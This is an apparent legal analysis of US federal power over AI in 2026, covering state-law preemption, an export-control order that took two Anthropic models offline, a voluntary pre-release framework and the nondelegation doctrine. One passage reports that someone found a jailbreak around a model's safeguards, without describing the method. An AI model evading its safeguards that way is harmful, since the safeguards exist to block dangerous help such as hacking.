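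Requiring a report burdens companies and users far less than refusing permission. The report can also give Congress the evidence it needs to decide on stronger controls, so it is hard to argue that the agency has taken that decision away from Congress.

Even so, the agency needs a purpose that its statute recognizes, and a company could raise free-speech objections if the agency made it publish its views on a model's risks rather than report facts confidentially. The agency would also need a separate power to act on what it learned.

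### State AI laws and the limits on deregulation

Agencies also need clear authority to remove rules. The 1994 telephone case, on which the major questions doctrine partly rests, was about deregulation. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* notes that courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting agencies displace state law in fields that states traditionally regulate.

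In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed four agencies to act against state AI laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026) describes their tasks. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that only the Justice Department had met the order's March 11 deadlines. The FTC's statement was still a proposal as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

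| Agency | Task | Action since |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Challenge state AI laws in court | Created a task force in January 2026; sued over Colorado's law |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and deny some broadband money to states that have them | Had published neither the list nor the funding policy by June |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws | Was still waiting for Commerce's list in June |
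| FTC | Explain when its statute overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | Proposed a statement on July 1 |

The order has influenced states even without a court ruling. The threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Neither state's decision shows that the agencies have the power they claim.

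#### The communications commission

The FCC had begun asking about state AI laws before Trump's order. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, pointed to Section 253 of the Communications Act. Section 253 forbids state and local rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company's ability to provide telecommunications service, and lets the FCC override them. Congress wrote it to stop states and cities from keeping new telephone companies out of the market.

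That month the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. It asked whether laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline service, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule*. PYMNTS reported that some companies urged the commission to read Section 253 broadly. In December, the 23 attorneys general, from both parties, replied that the FCC had never claimed the section let it oversee state regulation of "decisions made by software". They warned in their letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, that the same logic would let the commission regulate everything from self-driving cars to the practice of law.

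The attorneys general have a much stronger argument. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as carrying a user's information between points without changing it, whereas a chatbot produces new text in response to what the user sends. A state law that stopped a telephone company from using AI to route calls might fall under Section 253, but a law that makes a developer publish a safety plan does not stop anyone from providing telephone service.

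The federal disclosure standard that Trump's order asks the FCC to consider would need even more authority. The commission would have to show first that it may require AI developers to report anything, and then that its standard displaces the states' requirements. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, told senators that the commission's authority was "very dubious" because the Communications Act does not address AI, FedScoop reported. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* adds that the FCC's position on broadband weakens its case further. The commission treats broadband as a lightly regulated information service, and in 2019 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not bar states from regulating broadband because it had given up most of its own power to do so. The FCC will struggle to claim more power over the software people reach through the internet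 than it has over internet connections.

#### The trade commission

The FTC's argument has a sounder starting point. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency's two commissioners unanimously put out for comment, reasons that consumers expect an AI system to pursue their objectives, so a company that secretly steers the answers toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, may deceive them. If a state law required that deception, the company could not obey both the state and Section 5, and federal law would prevail.

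The proposal's main example is Colorado's law. The FTC fears that a developer that might be liable for its customers' discrimination will alter its model's answers to reduce that risk without telling users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the developer can obey the state law and tell users what it has done. The commission accepts that prominent disclosures can prevent deception.

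The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) shares the administration's goal of national AI rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, but it told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with Section 5. The FTC concedes that its statute contains no express preemption clause, and courts have long let state consumer protection laws operate alongside it. The FTC could still argue that a state law obstructs the purposes of Section 5 by making hidden changes more likely. ICLE thinks that argument is even weaker, because it relies on the statute's broad aims rather than its words.

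Even a final statement would not change the law. IAPP describes such statements as nonbinding guidance that cannot create new preemption, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would give the FTC's view weight only to the extent that its reasoning was persuasive. A developer could cite the statement when challenging a state law, but the court would have to decide for itself whether that law conflicted with federal law.

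The FTC's theory would also leave most state rules on frontier models in place. California's law for models trained with more than 10^26 operations requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require them to alter a model's truthful answers, so a developer can comply without deceiving anyone.

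## Export-control law as a licensing power

None of the domestic statutes mentions licensing AI models, but export-control law gives the Commerce Department an express power to license technology. In June 2026 the department used that power against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both offline worldwide within hours. The government withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court ruled on its legality.

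### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards to block dangerous requests, such as help with hacking. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it needs an export license for a stated item, and it takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States.

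The requirement would last until the Commerce Department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

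The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger of a jailbreak, a way someone had found to get around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the jailbreak could help someone get a cyberweapon working and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It had received only verbal evidence from the government.

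On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to Quartz (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the new letter also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and its partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that the letter did not mention Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a passage recording Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models.

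Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable was available again. Anthropic had added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a while, sent some routine coding requests to an older model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the company also promised the government access to models before release. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The filters applied to Americans as well as foreigners, so the export order led to changes in a product sold domestically.

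### The legal authority Commerce cited

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It gives the President broad authority and, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), directs the Secretary of Commerce to "require licenses or other authorizations" for exports of controlled items. It also directs the Secretary to set up a process for telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, so Congress plainly approved of these notices, known as is-informed letters. A willful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

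Lutnick relied on one section of the Act and one regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

#### Emerging technology: 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)

This section requires the Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which almost exactly describes an is-informed letter.

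But the section covers only technology that the government has identified through a process set out just before it. That process must involve several departments and include a public comment period. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the required steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

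Kessler's answer works for the Act's general power to send notices, but not for section 4817, which requires the government to identify the technology first. The government could reply that it had flagged AI as an emerging technology years earlier, as *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) notes. A court would then have to decide whether such a general label is enough to support an order against two particular models.

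#### Military intelligence: 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)

The regulation lets BIS require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence agency or support its work. It names China, Russia and several other countries. BIS reviews these applications with a "presumption of denial", so for most customers a license requirement would have amounted to a ban.

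This regulation does not obviously justify keeping a model from a Canadian. The government's best answer is that a customer in Toronto could pass access on to a Chinese agency. The regulation's text gives that argument some support, since it mentions "diversion" and does not limit the license requirement to direct shipments to the listed countries. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern.

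Even so, "specific exports" is an odd way to describe every foreign use of two models. The regulation also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on certain military items, such as those on the US Munitions List. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not explain which of these uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person.

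### Exports, deemed exports and releases

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so their reach depends on what counts as an export. Suppose a US company designs an advanced engine and keeps the plans on a computer in Ohio. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the export regulations, as BIS explains in its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, although information and software that the owner has published are exempt. But the company needs a license only if another provision, or an is-informed letter, requires one for a particular transfer.

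A company that emails plans from the United States to Germany has exported them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include any "shipment or transmission" out of the United States, which covers electronic files as well as physical goods.

Suppose the plans stay in Ohio, but the company shows them to an Indian engineer on a work visa. This is a deemed export to India, because the law treats releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the company could show the plans to an Indian engineer with a green card.

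A deemed export requires a release of technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. When the Indian engineer reads the plans, the technology is released to her. If she only rides in a car that has the engine, she benefits from the technology without learning it. In a 2016 rule quoted by the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS similarly explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one either.

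Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulation expressly excludes object code from that category. Sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export.

### Whether prompting a model is an export

A person who prompts Fable sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but the model stays on the servers where it runs. Rozenshtein identifies three things the government might claim to control.

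| Possible export | Argument for control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them |
| The answers | Some could help build or use a cyberweapon | Most have nothing to do with weapons |
| Access to the running model | Foreign users gain its abilities | BIS has treated remote software use as a service |

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal framework "at least facially plausible". He thinks it applies most clearly to the model's weights, but a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

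His argument about answers is more useful to the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a covered item, and covered items may include software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote instructions for such software, the instructions might be controlled technology. Anthropic would export them by sending them to a user in Toronto and release them by showing them to a foreign user in San Francisco.

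That theory does not by itself justify blocking a foreign user who wants help with a wedding speech. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so only a complete ban would work. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that weak. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export in itself.

The Harvard Law Review essay finds the government's position strained because a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has released. The essay also rejects the theory about answers, because Lutnick's letter named the models without mentioning any kind of output, and because an answer nobody has yet requested is at most potential access.

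Commerce could point to distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A determined programmer can work backward from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export.

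The comparison with object code is stronger for a foreign user in San Francisco than for one in Toronto, because the exclusion for object code does not apply to software that leaves the country. But neither user receives object code. The risk of distillation is also a better reason to restrict accounts that send millions of questions than to restrict a single Canadian programmer.

BIS's past practice strengthens the essay's case. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026. After *Loper Bright*, a court would probably give little weight to a new reading that contradicted them and appeared only in a private letter.

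IEEPA's exemption for informational materials may limit export controls as well as sanctions. The Export Control Reform Act forbids Commerce to control the export of anything that this part of IEEPA protects, and section 4817 repeats the prohibition. The Harvard Law Review essay, however, treats the exemption as a limit on sanctions that export controls lack. The exemption has exceptions, but it creates a problem for the theory that a model's answers are the export, because a written answer looks much more like informational material than weights do.

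Commerce could have issued a narrower order forbidding Anthropic to serve foreign military intelligence services. That order would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would not have taken Fable away from everyone else. The Act separately lets the President control what Americans do in relation to these services, even if no export is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) had already added license requirements for such support to the agency's regulations.

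Under the existing text, the government could probably require a license to send a frontier model's weights abroad. Its authority to require one for foreign users abroad is doubtful, and its authority over foreign users in the United States is even weaker, because it depends entirely on treating their use of the model as a release.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A customer challenged the order before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and to block enforcement in the meantime.

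Legion was in a better position to sue than most customers because it could argue that the order itself covered its Canadian programmers. American companies with only American staff had lost access because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, and the government might have blamed Anthropic, rather than the order, for their loss.

The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also raised the exemption for informational materials. Its APA claim faced a serious obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the APA's rules on agency procedure and judicial review. Courts can usually still hear a claim that officials acted entirely outside their statute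 or violated the Constitution, but they tend to require a plainer violation than they would under the APA. The government could even argue that *Loper Bright* does not govern export cases, because that decision relied on the APA's section on judicial review.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The order had lasted less than three weeks, and Legion sued only a week before it ended. The court never ruled on Commerce's theory, so Commerce could use it again.

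### The major questions argument

The case for calling the order a major question starts with its novelty, since nobody had used export controls to decide who could use an AI model. The department had sent is-informed letters before, often to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters are not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

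The order was also broad. Anthropic objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. If prompting a model is an export, Commerce can require a license for foreign use of any American model, and it can also take those models away from Americans as long as developers cannot sort users by nationality. A challenger would argue that Congress does not hide a power to shut down an industry's main products in a definition of "export".

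The government has better arguments than the EPA had in *West Virginia* or the President had in the tariff case. Congress used the word "licenses" in the Export Control Reform Act and described individual notices. The Act dates from 2018, and Congress meant its section on emerging technologies to cover inventions it could not yet name. The Act's stated purposes include keeping items from people who would disrupt critical infrastructure, which is close to what officials feared from Fable. Cremean argues that the Act's drafters deliberately left agencies room to interpret it expansively, and that courts usually uphold agencies' export decisions. BIS also has long experience of deciding which technologies are dangerous in foreign hands.

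National security would also help the government, since three justices would exempt foreign affairs statutes from the doctrine. Judges may also hesitate to question the government's assessment of a threat. A divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported.

Nobody disputes that Commerce may license exports, but the government's argument that using a hosted model is an export is much weaker. The tariff case involved a similar distinction, between regulating imports and taxing them. A court that applied the major questions doctrine to the Fable order would want clear authority for treating use as export, and the references to licenses do not provide it.

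A judge might not need the major questions doctrine to decide a challenge to an is-informed letter. Justice Kagan objected that the tariffs bypassed more specific limits, and the same objection would apply if the letter lets Commerce control an emerging technology without the interagency process and public comment that Congress required. The Act also directs the government to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency letter.

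The government could try to narrow the case by describing the order as a temporary recall of one company's defective models. But Anthropic maintained that rival models could find the same flaws, and the House members asked whether Commerce had tested those models. If Commerce had not, the order looks more like a claim of power to control any capable model.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

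In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to technology that export law already covers. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown, which reads it as a legislative judgment that BIS needed new authority to do this. Rozenshtein likewise says the House passed the bill because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American online software.

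The bill is useful evidence of how people understood the law before the Fable order. It is consistent with the three advisory opinions. The House voted five months before Lutnick's letter, so it could not have been reacting to Anthropic's dispute with the administration.

The bill is weaker evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because only one chamber voted on it, more than seven years after the Act. Under Justice Gorsuch's approach, a court could use the bill to help show that remote access is a major question, but not to interpret the word "export".

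If the bill were enacted, it would help the government a great deal, because Congress would have explicitly authorized control of access. Commerce would still have to justify restricting a particular model for every foreigner. A Senate defeat would hurt the government, but not decisively.

### Controls on weights and chips

Commerce has also written public rules on AI exports, which avoid some of the legal problems of the Fable order. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added certain model weights to the list of controlled technologies and capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

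Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips remotely in overseas data centers, without importing them. In November 2026 the department addressed this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a license requirement now covers advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

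| Measure | What needs a license | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exports of certain weights and advanced chips | Public rule | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| Anthropic letter, June 2026 | Foreign access to two models | Letter to one company | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centers serving Chinese companies | Public rule | Took effect on November 19, 2026 |

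The Diffusion Rule fits the Export Control Reform Act better than the Anthropic letter does, because sending weights abroad transmits the whole model, which the recipient can run without the developer's help. A challenger could still argue that the rule's caps on chips raise a major question because of their cost to the industry, but would have trouble denying that selling a chip abroad is an export.

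The November rule concerns remote use but does not depend on the theory behind the Anthropic letter. A chip in a Malaysian data center has left the United States, and Commerce has long set conditions on how buyers may use exported goods. Fable, by contrast, stayed on Anthropic's servers. Commerce can therefore control some remote access by licensing the equipment, but this does not cover a foreign company that rents chips in Ohio. The Remote Access Security Act would help close that gap.

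Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a temporary listing of the technical features of concern if the administration wants to control models again. Developers could then tell in advance which models need a license. A public listing would address the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company, but not the objection that prompting a model is not an export.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaims any intention to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only what its own section authorizes, so it did not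 stop Lutnick from relying on the Export Control Reform Act.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework has become voluntary in name only. On June 26, two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release in July. It reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret.

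Kessler's testimony supports the critics. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

But a request is legally different from an order. Courts use both doctrines to test a legal power that an official claims. An official who asks OpenAI to delay a launch claims no power to compel the delay, and OpenAI can agree without anyone's permission. A court would therefore have no statutory grant of power to interpret or strike down. It might also find no final agency action to review, and a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would have to show that the government, not OpenAI, caused the delay.

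That protection depends on the framework staying voluntary in practice. A developer could argue that Kessler's remark, together with the Anthropic order, turned a request into a command. Its case would be much stronger if officials had told it to expect an is-informed letter unless it delayed a particular model. The government would then have to defend the threat under export law, which would reopen the question of whether access is an export.

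Few developers are likely to bring that case, because delaying a launch for 30 days harms them less than losing a finished model for an unknown period while a court decides. Anthropic believed the order against it was mistaken, yet it complied the same evening and negotiated.

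## The nondelegation doctrine: what Congress may hand over

Even if Congress clearly gave the Commerce Department power to license frontier models, a developer could argue that the Constitution forbids Congress to delegate that much power. Challengers have made that argument against federal statutes for two centuries, but the Supreme Court has struck down a law for delegating legislative power to the executive branch only twice, both times in 1935.

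An AI licensing law would therefore probably survive if Congress wrote even modest limits into it. The law would be at greater risk of being struck down if it let an agency define crimes or made the release of a model depend on a private auditor's verdict.

### The intelligible principle

*Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham, 2025) traces the idea behind the doctrine at least to John Locke, who argued in 1690 that the people had delegated lawmaking to the legislature, so the legislature could not pass it on to anyone else. Chief Justice Marshall brought the idea into American law in 1825. He also accepted that Congress could make a general provision and let others "fill up the details", and he admitted that nobody had drawn an exact line between what Congress must decide itself and what it may leave to others.

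The current test comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President adjust tariffs to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs. Chief Justice Taft upheld the law because it laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. Courts now ask whether a statute makes clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

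The two provisions the Court struck down in 1935 were both part of the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Court rejected a section that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, because Congress had not indicated when he should do so. *Schechter Poultry v. United States* concerned "codes of fair competition", which trade groups drafted for their own industries and the President approved. A Brooklyn poultry business had broken its code by, among other things, selling an unfit chicken. The Court held unanimously that Congress could not give the President "unfettered discretion" to make whatever laws he thought would help trade and industry recover (quoted in Reason, 2025).

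The Court has since accepted very general language:

| Power | Guidance in the statute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban shipments of excess oil | None | Struck down, 1935 |
| Approve codes for whole industries | "Fair competition" | Struck down, 1935 |
| License radio stations | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" | Upheld, 1943 |
| Fix wartime prices | "Generally fair and equitable" | Upheld, 1944 |
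| Recover money from military contractors | "Excessive profits" | Upheld, 1948 |
| Set national air quality standards | "Requisite to protect the public health" | Upheld, 2001 |

The radio case is the closest to AI licensing, because Congress let an agency decide who could enter a new industry. The comparison is imperfect because radio frequencies are limited and an agency had to choose among applicants, whereas one company's AI model does not stop another company from running its own.

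The air quality case, *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), gives the clearest account of how the test works. An appeals court had found no intelligible principle in the Clean Air Act because the EPA had no criterion for deciding how much pollution was too much. Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that the Act's word "requisite" means neither more nor less strict than necessary, and that Congress need not specify the exact amount of harm it will tolerate. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. It can leave a minor definition entirely to an agency, but it must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy.

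Scalia also held that an agency cannot fix a defective statute by adopting strict limits of its own, because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In the earlier example, where a law let the Secretary of Commerce license AI models on any terms, careful regulations could not make the law constitutional.

### Gorsuch's alternative

By 2017, according to Whittingham, two scholars had identified a "predictable pattern" in which every few years an appeals court strikes down a statute in one of these cases and the Supreme Court reverses the decision. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) nearly broke the pattern. The case concerned a 2006 law that requires people convicted of sex offenses to register with the authorities. The law let the Attorney General "specify the applicability" of this requirement to the about half a million people who already had such convictions.

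The Court upheld the law 5–3. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read it as requiring the Attorney General to register the earlier offenders as soon as feasible, so he controlled only the transition. Justice Alito provided the fifth vote but said he would support reconsidering the test once a majority was willing.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He thought the law let the Attorney General register all of these people, some of them or none, which amounted to letting the nation's chief prosecutor write a criminal code. In his view, Taft's "intelligible principle" was a passing comment that later courts had mistaken for a test. Gorsuch would allow Congress to do three things instead:

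- It may decide the policy that governs private conduct and let an agency fill up the details.
- It may write a rule that takes effect if the executive finds a stated fact. An 1810 law, for instance, made trade restrictions depend on whether the President found that Britain or France still interfered with American shipping.
- It may give the executive a task that is not legislative, such as discretion over a matter on which the President already has constitutional authority.

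Under the present test, a court checks whether Congress gave the agency usable guidance, while Gorsuch would have it check whether Congress or the agency made the important policy choice.

Justice Kavanaugh had joined the Court too late to take part in *Gundy*, but he soon wrote that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration. In July 2024 Thomas counted at least five justices who had expressed interest in reconsidering the Court's approach. In the next case, two of them, Roberts and Kavanaugh, were not ready to change it.

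### FCC v. Consumers' Research

The case concerned a charge that appears on many American phone bills. Under a 1996 law, the FCC must make basic communications services available across the country, including in places where they are unprofitable. Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for rural areas, low-income customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Most companies pass the cost on to their customers.

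Congress set no rate and no maximum. Every quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls. If the programs will cost $2 billion and the companies expect $6 billion in revenue, for example, each company pays a third of its revenue. According to the dissent, the rate had risen from about 4 percent to 37 percent since the fund's early years, and annual payments had grown from $2.29 billion to $8.59 billion. The majority disputed the choice of starting year. Whittingham points out that the rate rose partly because the revenue it is charged on had shrunk.

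Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, sued with a telephone company and several consumers. They argued that Congress had handed the FCC an unlimited power to tax, and that the FCC had then handed part of its power to the private company that prepares the estimates. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them by nine votes to seven. The majority held that the two steps together were unconstitutional, without deciding whether either would be on its own.

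The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, in June 2025. Kagan wrote for the majority, which included Roberts, Kavanaugh and Justice Barrett.

#### The limits Kagan found

The 1996 law requires contributions to be "sufficient" to support universal service. Kagan read that word to mean that the FCC may raise neither less nor more than the programs need. Other provisions limit what the programs can include. They identify who should benefit and give criteria for choosing which services to support, such as whether a service is essential to education or public health and whether most households already buy it.

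The law defines universal service as an "evolving" level of service, which the FCC redefines as technology changes. The challengers argued that this let the FCC expand the program at will. Kagan found no constitutional problem, because each new definition must still satisfy the criteria Congress wrote.

#### The demand for a number

The challengers argued that a revenue-raising statute needs a fixed rate or a numerical cap. Kagan rejected this for several reasons. The Court had already declined to apply a stricter test to taxes, in the 1928 tariff case and again in 1989. The rule would also threaten other agencies that finance themselves without a cap, such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. And Congress could satisfy it with a number too high to restrain anyone, whereas a word like "sufficient" imposes a real limit.

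She also refused to make the result depend on whether the payment was a tax or a fee, a distinction she considered unworkable.

#### The concurrence and the dissent

Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion and wrote separately. He thought the current test had lasted partly because a stricter one might interfere with the President's power to carry out the laws. He also thought the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had already addressed many of the concerns about broad delegations, and that the nondelegation doctrine has even less force in national security and foreign affairs.

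He worried mainly about independent agencies, whose leaders the President cannot freely dismiss. He suggested either giving the President more control over them or applying a stricter version of the test to them. The Court later took up the issue of presidential control in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He might therefore be less willing to uphold a delegation to a new AI commission whose members are protected from removal than one to the Commerce Department.

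Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, regarded the payment as a tax. He found no historical example of an executive agency taxing people domestically unless Congress had set the rate. He argued that a fee was different because the cost of the service or the value of the benefit limits the amount. He found "universal service" too vague to provide a similar limit. He also accused Kagan of rewriting the law by treating its criteria as mandatory, when the FCC had treated them as factors to weigh. He concluded that the Court had made "feeble" efforts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, although it had vigorously enforced other parts of the separation of powers.

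*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review comment on the case, observes that Justice Kagan avoids nondelegation problems by reading statutes narrowly. She had done the same in *Gundy*. Her method usually saves the statute, but the limits she finds in it bind the agency. An AI developer could therefore lose its constitutional challenge to a licensing law and still win a ruling that the agency may refuse licenses only for reasons related to public safety.

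### After the telephone case

At the tariff argument in November 2025, Gorsuch asked the government's lawyer what would stop Congress from "just abdicating all responsibility" over foreign commerce (quoted in Root, 2026, *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power*). The Court decided the case by interpreting the emergency statute, so it did not have to answer him. Thomas, writing only for himself in dissent, gave an answer that would let Congress hand over a great deal of power.

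Thomas connects the doctrine to the Constitution's guarantee that the government will not take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In his view, only Congress may make the rules under which the government deprives people of those things, but it may freely delegate many of its other powers. He included the power to tax imports among those it may delegate because he thinks the founding generation regarded importing goods as a privilege that the government could withhold, not as a right.

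No other justice joined that opinion. Its main difficulty is the text of Article I, which gives Congress "all" the legislative powers it lists and makes no exception for foreign trade. The theory also depends on an old distinction between rights and privileges that is hard to apply to a modern economy. An import tax, for example, takes money from an American business, and that money is the business's property.

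If Thomas applied his theory to AI, his vote would probably depend on whether the customers were abroad or in the United States. Exporting a model looks like the foreign trade that Congress may leave to the President. Releasing a model to other Americans looks more like an ordinary use of liberty and property, so he would expect Congress to set the rule.

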